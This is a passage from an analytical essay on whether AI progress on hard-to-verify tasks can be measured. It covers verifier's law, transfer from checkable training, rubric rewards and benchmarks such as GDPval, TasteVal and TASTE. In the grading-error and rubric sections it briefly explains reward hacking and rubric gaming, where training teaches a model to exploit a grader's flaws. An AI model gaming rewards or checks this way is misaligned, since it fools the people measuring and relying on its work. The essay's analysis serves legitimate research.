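Training adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for the correct attempts and −0.25 for the incorrect ones.

Without a check, there is no reward and the cycle stops. It also stops if all eight attempts fail, because every *A* is then zero. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models from a three-year period on one research task. The earliest models did so badly that their attempts contained nothing for a check to score. A task that is useless for training one generation of models can therefore be useful for training a later one.

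The cycle is impractical when checking is slow. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics in 2.6 hours, over 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts each. A person checking those 61,440 attempts at 3.5 minutes each, the rate of METR's maintainers, would have needed 3,584 hours. Hiring more people would shorten the checking, but it would not help when the result itself takes time to appear. If each reward depended on how many customers a company lost over six months, 60 rounds would take 30 years.

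The effect of grading errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. If the grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers, which drives learning, is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. A measured gain on a benchmark shrinks by the same factor. If the errors are random, more attempts can make up for this. If the grader always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, a benchmark score would only be wrong, but training makes that kind of answer more common, which is called reward hacking.

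### Wei's prediction

Wei turned this reasoning into what he calls verifier's law, that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for easy verification: people agree on what a good solution is, and checks are fast, can run in bulk, track quality closely and can rank solutions. When all five hold, a developer can update the model many times and learn a lot from each update.

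Popular benchmarks also meet the first four conditions, so the tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to plot progress on. Most benchmarks mark each solution only as a pass or a fail, but Wei points out that averaging over many tasks produces a graded score.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, gives a similar list of conditions for an AI to be able to practise a task. The AI must be able to make many attempts, get an automatic reward for each, and start again from the same position. Wei does not mention the last condition, which rules out a good deal of messy work. For example, a company that loses customers under one pricing plan can't start again with the same customers to test another.

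Wei's explanation is stronger than his evidence for it. He observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. To show that AI solved them because they are easy to verify, he would need a similar record for tasks that are hard to verify, and few exist. Verifiability also can't be the only factor. Programs can score both software tasks and simple computer use, yet METR found AI about two years further behind on computer use than on software tasks.

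The law may also group together tasks that are hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One of its readers expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. That seems right, since a developer can pay for an expensive check, but spending more won't make people agree on what makes a good research agenda.

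### Agents that check their own work

Wei's argument is about training. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that easy checking also helps after training, when the model is in use. An AI agent can write tests for its program, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat until its budget runs out.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time. It has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a test reveals every mistake and the agent can try each step up to three times, its chance rises to 98.8%. This optimistically assumes that the test misses nothing and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

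On some tasks, a developer can check a model's answers during training, but the model can't check its own answers while it works. For example, a developer can use an answer key to train a model on exam questions, but the model can't consult the key when it answers a new question. Greenblatt thinks AI is much better at tasks it can check for itself than at tasks only the developer can check, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can easily check is much smaller. If that is right, AI's advantage on checkable tasks comes more from being able to test and fix its work than from being trained on such tasks.

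Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that METR's tasks are much closer to the companies' ordinary work than to the easily checked software tasks.

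The estimates rest partly on two software projects that Greenblatt gave to AI agents. Each project would take people 3 to 30 person-years. Given guidance that took one or two hours to write, and occasional reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low. In a third project, the agents had to improve an AI system that people had already optimized. Success was easy to measure there too, but the agents made only a few days' to slightly over a week's progress, mostly because they weren't good at finding ideas or choosing which to pursue.

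The difference between these projects supports the reply to Greenblatt that the big software projects are easy to divide into parts. Cotra makes a similar point about long projects. When the goal is to copy an existing program, a worker can pick one failing test, look up what the original program does and fix that one thing. Thousands of people, each spending a few days on it, could probably finish the project this way. Like the agents, they would write messy code and make errors wherever there was no test. On this view, the agents' horizon may be only a few days.

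Greenblatt broadly accepts this but notes that an AI that can do a week's work at a time could still be very useful if it can combine many such weeks. The reply means that the 20-fold gap doesn't measure how much training on checkable tasks helps, because some of the gap comes from testing and repair and some from how easily the work can be divided.

### Do skills carry over?

Developers can't train AI directly on a business strategy, but this would matter little if training on mathematics and code also improved everything else. The philosopher Toby Ord expects such training to bring smaller gains on unverifiable tasks and to level off at a lower point. Todd (2026, *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*) argues that skills do carry over, and that verifiability is a matter of degree, so standard training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer. He estimates that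 AI is a couple of years behind on these tasks, citing rising scores on tests of judgement among other evidence, but concedes that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

Greenblatt agrees more with Ord. In his experience, good judgement doesn't currently transfer well between domains. He thinks judgement improves mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, except in domains that developers train on heavily. He guesses that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

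The early experiments on transfer appear to contradict each other. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but got 0.3 points worse on questions about law, finance, medicine and general facts. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. None improved significantly outside its own area.

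By contrast, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports broad gains after training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% on a mathematics contest, from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark, from 10.7% to 65.4% on planning, and from 10.0% to 28.2% on questions about a conversation. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions to the same problems, its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to about 42%, so the training method matters as well as the subject.

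Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant does, so some of its large gains may come from learning to give a proper answer. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that already had this skill. Their results on law and medicine are also hard to interpret. The copy they trained on those kinds of subjects got worse at them too, so it is not surprising that training on mathematics didn't help.

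Both studies used tests that a program can grade, even in law and medicine. Their results show whether skills carry over to new subjects, but not whether they carry over to work without a clear answer.

### From mathematics to open-ended requests

Yin and colleagues tested the second kind of transfer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies trained on questions with an answer key. Another trained on open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a reward model, a separate AI model that learns from human preferences to score whole answers. On the two open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judged how often each copy's answers beat a reference model's.

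| Training | Mathematics | Coding | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, with answer key | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, with reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Skills carried over from mathematics to open-ended requests, but only in part. The copy trained on mathematics gained about two-thirds as much as the chat-trained copy on each open-ended benchmark, measured on the logistic scale that METR and the ECI use.

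This experiment also provides some evidence of Ord's lower plateau, but only for skills that carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended requests. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with reference answers, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. But the chat-trained copies kept improving as the researchers added prompts, from 34.8% on AlpacaEval with 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000.

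The mathematics results do not fit verifier's law well. The chat-trained copy was trained without an answer key, yet it improved almost as much on mathematics and coding as the copies trained with one. At this scale, fast progress on checkable tasks did not require a precise check, although the copy trained with an answer key did slightly better on the hardest mathematics contests. A precise check may matter more in the much longer training that leading developers do, because a model has more time to learn to exploit the flaws in a reward model.

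The open-ended scores also come from a language model, which may score the same features highly as the reward model does. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different judge. The chat-trained copy stayed ahead, but all the scores fell, and its lead over the mathematics copy on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. Both judges rate chat answers, which is very different from finding out whether a business strategy worked.

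### Training without an answer key

Developers have several substitutes for an answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade. Developers can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case in which the rubric has a single pass-or-fail criterion, which fits Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites one project where combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

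A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing better work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories beat the original model's only 55–65% of the time and soon stopped improving. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray foreign words. When the researchers trained on one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

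Motwani and colleagues therefore kept changing what the model was rewarded for. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories, and every 100 training steps the researchers added a criterion that counted for half the reward. The win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. On a benchmark of health advice, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

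This supports Todd's claim that training still works on less verifiable tasks, and it also shows some of the extra work involved. Comparing eight stories with one another takes 28 judgements per criterion, or 364 with a list of 13 criteria. A program can check eight answers to a mathematics problem with eight simple comparisons. People also had to write the criteria and decide when to add them. Even after training, the model's stories beat those of an untrained model twice its size only 40% of the time.

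Nobody has measured how much more training hard-to-check tasks need in general. A commenter on *Is there a 'generalization barrier' between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* guesses that practising on a nearby checkable task takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as practising on the target task. A constant factor of that size would delay progress but not stop it. A plateau like the one in Yin and colleagues' experiment would be more serious, because no amount of extra practice on checkable tasks would overcome it.

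### How biased are the measured trends?

Epoch AI compares relying on clean, automatic benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. RLVR makes the problem worse because developers also concentrate their training on tasks that can be checked automatically. The experiments suggest that measured trends overstate progress on open-ended work, though probably not enormously. If the estimated two-thirds transfer held for time horizons and across generations of models, the doubling time for open-ended work would be 50% longer than the measured one, but the estimate comes from one small model and two chat benchmarks.

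The experiments are better evidence about levels of performance than about rates of improvement, because each one compares models after a single round of training. A forecaster needs to know how the difference changes from one generation to the next. The leading developers also train on far more varied tasks than a university group can, which may improve transfer.

Several tests could measure the bias more directly. One would use the appearance of reasoning models in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have since improved more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models. If RLVR caused this acceleration and its benefits transfer poorly to work that only people can grade, progress on that work should have accelerated less at the same date. To check this, researchers could mix saved answers from older models with new ones and have experts grade them all without knowing which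 answers are old.

A developer could also train two models that are identical except that one gets no practice on a particular checkable subject. Any improvement that model showed on the subject would come from transfer from its other training, and the other model's lead would show the benefit of direct practice. The results would be easy to score, but running the experiment with a leading model would be expensive.

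An evaluator could measure Greenblatt's second effect by giving agents the same software tasks with and without tests they can run, then scoring both groups with hidden tests. If the agents without tests improve just as quickly from one generation to the next, being able to check their own work raises agents' scores but does not make them improve faster.

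## Can judgement and research taste be measured over time?

With trend data on open-ended work, forecasters wouldn't need to guess how well skills carry over from checkable tasks. Several groups have tried to collect such data since 2025, despite the strong claim that only verifiable tasks yield trend data. Instead of an answer key, they use experts' opinions of finished work, expert ratings that a model has to match, or a consequence of good judgement that a computer can count.

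### Comparing AI work with a professional's

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. A model gets the same instructions and files. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the two versions, without knowing which is the model's, and picks the better one or rates them equal.

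Legal briefs and care plans have no single correct answer, but each model's work is compared with the same professional work. Forecasters can therefore plot the share of comparisons that each new model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

The graders often disagreed with one another, giving the same verdict only about 71% of the time. Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently picks the better piece of work with probability *r*. Two graders then agree with probability

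*r*² + (1 − *r*)²,

which is 0.71 when *r* is 0.82. A model whose work was always better than the professional's would win only 82% of these comparisons, and a model whose work was better 70% of the time would win 63%. Like any stable grading error, this shrinks the trend without hiding it.

Grading is also slow. An expert takes more than an hour to make each comparison, so grading one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks takes over 220 hours. OpenAI built an AI grader that agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But if the AI grader rates a style that newer models share more highly than the experts do, its scores will show progress that the experts would not see.

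GDPval doesn't test whether a model can decide that a client needs a brief, collect the relevant files or describe the desired result, because someone has done this before the model starts. The model also delivers its work once, with no questions from the client and no second draft.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, has longer and more varied tasks. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animated videos, building designs and small games. Each project took a freelancer about 29 hours on average. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best of six AI agents met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

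In both benchmarks, people compare AI work with paid human work, but the best scores in autumn 2025 were nearly 50% on one and 2.5% on the other, which uses freelance projects. Those projects are about four times as long, which would explain only about a third of the gap on METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6. The rest probably comes from differences in file types and scoring rules. A forecaster who asks how good AI is at "professional work" can therefore get very different answers, depending on who chose the work.

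### Matching the experts' ratings

A cheaper method is to pay experts once to judge some material and then have every new model judge it too. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark from Redwood Research, uses this method. Todd describes it as a collection of over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts scored each argument, and a program compares the models' scores with theirs.

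Todd reports steady, rapid improvement over three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will reach parity with human experts in the first half of 2028. This forecast extends the trend by about one to one and a half years, which is modest compared with the three years of data. However, agreement with experts has a maximum, so progress must eventually slow, and nobody knows whether that will happen before or after parity.

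METR (2026) used the LMCA benchmark as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. This weakens Wei's prediction that benchmarks without agreed answers would struggle to become popular, although LMCA avoids part of the problem by treating the experts' ratings as the answers.

Because LMCA compares models' ratings with experts' ratings, it can track models as they approach the experts' level, but it also can't show a model overtaking them. Suppose the experts are right about 80 of 100 arguments. A model that judged all 100 correctly would agree with them on only 80, while a model that copied their mistakes would agree on all 100. Rating an argument may also be easier than thinking of one. Todd mentions another Redwood evaluation, in which models write comments on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. Models have made similar progress on it,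 so the improvement is probably not limited to giving ratings.

Research proposals have been much harder. TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, recruited researchers to rate them, and kept 92 pairs where people tended to agree on the better one. Even on these pairs, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would match the benchmark's label only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

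A score of 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If ten models all chose at random, the best of them would reach 60% about a third of the time. The result is good evidence that models were worse than people at this task, but only weak evidence that they had any skill at it.

With only 92 pairs, TASTE is also too small to measure a trend unless progress is very fast, so flat scores would not establish that research judgement had stalled. Someone guessing would match 41 or fewer of the labels about one time in six, so a score of 41 from a newer model would be weak evidence of a decline. A benchmark would need roughly 1,500 pairs to reliably distinguish a model that matches 60% of the labels from one that matches 65%, or fewer if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

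A larger version would be expensive because researchers disagree so often about proposals. Anthropic dealt with this by keeping the pairs with more agreement, but this removes the disputed cases, where a research leader's judgement matters most. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, not which one would have led to better results.

Some people object to such benchmarks because developers can train on them. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators replied that it is unclear how well gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark carry over to others, and that models would be much stronger by now if this were easy. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a score still reflects research judgement once a developer starts training models to raise it.

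### Counting the computing power that good choices save

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures the results of carrying out a model's choices instead of relying on expert opinions. It gives models eight open-ended problems from AI research. Todd gives the example of fine-tuning a model for a particular task, where the quality of the result can be measured. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for all models, so a model can't gain an advantage by writing better code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

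Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on the same problems, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably beat the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt.

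Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different trends. Suppose an expert scores 40 points after 10 hours of computing, 55 after 15 hours and 70 after 40 hours, and three successive models each use the full 40 hours.

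| Model | Final score | Time in which the expert reached that score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 40 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| Middle | 55 | 15 hours | 0.38 |
| Newest | 70 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

The score rises by 15 points each time, but the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 and then by 2.7. The expert's progress slows towards the end of the run, so the last few points take a lot of computing time to gain. If this happened in TasteVal, part of the acceleration comes from the shape of the learning curve and not from faster improvement in the models' choices.

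A company that wants to know how much computing it could save should use the multiplier. The choice of measure matters more to a forecaster than almost anything else in the study. At the faster rate, the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year, and the final scores would less than double. Todd finds it interesting that TasteVal scores accelerated around the start of 2026, just as AI research at Anthropic was speeding up, but the final scores make that coincidence less convincing.

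TasteVal measures judgement, because the model has to decide for itself which experiments to run. But Sherburn defines research taste as picking interesting problems as well as designing experiments and interpreting their results, and TasteVal supplies the problems. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* makes the same division, between strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", and tactical taste, "choosing how to climb the mountain". TasteVal covers tactical taste on problems where a researcher's performance can be scored within days. It would count an experiment that didn't raise the score as wasted compute, even if the experiment led to a new line of research two years later. TasteVal therefore measures the checkable part of research taste, though this part is larger than the strong claim implies.

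### Choosing the question

At least in political science, AI seems to be weaker at strategic taste (choosing questions) than at tactical taste (designing studies). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist on a benchmark called SnyderBench. The newest models designed better studies than those in the political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Most human political scientists would probably fail too, because a leading researcher's published ideas have survived years of selection.

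Researchers' later work can also substitute for the answer key. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and had them write over 90,000 proposals in four fields. It then compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

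IdeaTaste doesn't need a panel of judges because it uses the choices thousands of researchers have already made about which ideas to pursue. But researchers follow fashion, funding and one another. An excellent idea that nobody worked on in 2026 would score nothing, well below a dull one that hundreds of people worked on. The comparison therefore measures how well a model predicts what a field will work on, which overlaps with research taste but isn't the same.

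Anthropic appears to have measured smaller strategic decisions in real research sessions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a judge rated Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Choosing the next step in an existing project is closer to TasteVal than to choosing a research agenda. The judge saw the proposals but not their results, so a step that sounded clever could score well even if it produced nothing useful.

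### METR's judgement tasks

METR's evaluations contain similar evidence of a gap between carrying out work and deciding what matters. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but that comparison doesn't establish how much its judgement had improved. Such qualitative remarks are useful, but forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from them.

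In one judgement task in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers are well placed to do this because designing evaluations is their job.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two results that seem to conflict. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

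Both results can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design could be competent enough to pass as a serious attempt but still not be worth running, because the idea is too obvious or METR already has something better. If the bar meant "useful to METR", the two results would contradict each other unless the ratings were averages or came from different sets of designs.

The first reading seems more likely. On that reading, the designs improved while the number of useful ones stayed at zero, so a forecaster should ask for ratings as well as verdicts. But two verbal ratings a year apart show only the direction of progress, not whether "useful" is six months or five years away.

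The same article reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits LMCA's forecast of parity in 2028. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley as a professor, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

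### Partial credit and pass or fail

A 2026 experiment on reproducing research shows how much information a pass-or-fail verdict can leave out. A participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, asked 12 models to recreate an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In the 2018 experiment, the judge is a small neural network that has to recognize a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They choose the pixels with a search program that simulates how the game might continue.

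The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction of the experiment, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 set up the digit classifier properly but made mistakes elsewhere, such as having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts blank. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate procedure, in one attempt. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two debaters cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

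Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as pass or fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, and tracking that number would have shown progress about three years before the pass-or-fail results changed.

Arithmetic explains much of the jump. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability *q*, it meets 14*q* of them on average and passes, by meeting all 14, with probability *q*¹⁴.

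| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4.4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% on the parts of a task has made a lot of progress, but a forecaster who watches three attempts at the whole task will probably see three failures both times. Partial credit shows that progress and also gives the forecaster scores above zero, which any extrapolation needs. The Remote Labor Index gets a similar benefit by having reviewers compare the agents' work directly and turning the results into ratings. Newer models generally had higher ratings, even though hardly any of their work was acceptable.

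Partial credit can also mislead, because the formula assumes that the requirements are about equally hard and that models fail them independently. If 13 of the 14 are routine and the last requires a new idea, partial credit will rise smoothly to 13 and may stay there for years. The chance of passing then depends almost entirely on the last requirement, and results on the other 13 are little help in predicting whether a model will meet it. This could be true of METR's evaluation designs, where a competent but obvious proposal might do well on most criteria.

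The debate experiment can't establish how often this happens. It covers one task, with three attempts per model and a list of requirements written by one person. More importantly, the 2018 paper had already supplied the idea and the method, so the researcher knew what a correct version contained before writing the list. Nobody could write such a list for an unsolved research problem. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment or code for it. The result shows that, on a task combining coding with some conceptual work, partial progress was visible early, but it doesn't show that research taste is improving unseen in the same way.

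Rubrics extend the same method to tasks without a known solution, because they can list the qualities of good work instead of the parts of a particular answer. Even poor attempts receive a score, and the standard is easier to keep constant. But the score covers only what the rubric's writer thought of. A legal memo could address every listed issue, cite every listed case and still recommend a settlement that the client would never accept. A rubric also becomes less reliable as a measure once developers use it as a training reward.

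A low pass rate can be uninformative. Todd cites a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. It is impossible to tell from a score of zero whether GPT-5.4 was close to succeeding or far from it. The two scores also seem to come from different versions of the benchmark, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

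### Which skills now have a trend?

GDPval, LMCA and TasteVal contradict the strong claim, but someone who holds it could reply that these benchmarks made their tasks verifiable. That is fair for LMCA, because a program can instantly check whether a model predicted the experts' rating of an argument, even though people still dispute whether the argument is good. It is also fair for TasteVal, which turns good judgement into a number that a computer can calculate. The reply doesn't work for GDPval, because experts have to read each new model's work and often disagree about it. If that counts as verifiable, then so does anything that has been scored, which makes the strong claim true by definition and useless for forecasting.

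The table shows how much evidence there is for each skill.

| Skill | Replacement for the answer key | Dated evidence | Trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing professional documents (GDPval) | Experts compare the work with a professional's | At least eight models, from 2024 and 2025 | Yes |
| Completing freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Reviewers decide if a client would accept the work | Six agents at launch, all from 2025 | Weak, because pass rates were near zero |
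| Rating conceptual arguments (LMCA) | Experts' ratings | Models from about three years | Yes, up to the experts' level |
| Choosing experiments for a given problem (TasteVal) | Computing power saved | 20 models, 2023 to 2026 | Yes, but the rate depends on the measure |
| Judging research proposals (TASTE) | Researchers' preferences | One round of tests, in 2026 | No |
| Designing evaluations (METR) | Staff ratings | Two rating levels, a year apart | Direction only |
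| Reproducing a known experiment | A list of 14 requirements | 12 models, one task | Yes, for that task |
| Choosing research questions (SnyderBench, IdeaTaste) | Published research | One round of each test | No |

Most of these series are short. TasteVal's fast trend covers about ten months, or just over three doublings, and a few unusual models could change it considerably. By comparison, METR's original time horizons covered about six years and more than ten doublings. Creative writing has a longer record, and Todd reports steadily rising scores when people compare models' writing side by side, but these scores are preference ratings with no fixed standard.

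None of these benchmarks shows a trend in business strategy, managing people, negotiation or choosing research questions. Choosing research questions may be the easiest of these to track. Hall and Myers could compare next year's models with the same political scientist's work, provided the judges kept to the same standard. Repeating IdeaTaste would be harder, because newer models will have been trained on the papers from 2026. Zhong and colleagues would need to move the cutoff forward and compare each generation of models with a different year of research.

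## What do records of real work add?

Records of real work cover some of the tasks that benchmarks leave out. Researchers at AI companies routinely give tasks to AI agents, and their employers can store each request with its date and the agent's output. These tasks come from the job itself, so they can be vague or depend on private context. But both the models and the tasks change over time, and either change can raise the success rate.

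Evidence about real work or real companies also comes from controlled trials that time people using AI and from assessments by outsiders who have seen a company's private data.

### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures its own agents. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent did what a researcher asked. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

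In November, OpenAI's follow-up report of the same name gave newer figures based on an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Because the log leaves out uncertain outcomes, it has some of the same gaps as a benchmark. It can show that a training script runs after an agent repairs it, but it may never show whether an agent's suggestion to drop an experiment was wise. The omissions could also change the rates. If the classifier had been unsure about 30% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, the true rate for October could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Researchers also delegate little strategic work to agents. When OpenAI sorted its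 agents' output by kind of work in September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

Agents' success varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, they succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Verifiability doesn't obviously explain the difference, since engineers can test this code for speed and correct output. Monitoring may look easy partly because an agent that reports no problems is often right.

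The unaided rates also understate how useful the agents are. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that still held in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of these tasks when allowed some help. An intervention could be anything from one sentence of missing context to a major rescue.

Interviews gave a less favourable picture of the agents' judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

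### How far are company records from benchmarks?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with OpenAI's data and with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark-based time horizons of the companies' models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models from any company on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes, respectively.

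Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components.

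OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's argument. The midpoints of the two time bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. Fitting METR's success curve through the two rates for each month gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
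| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

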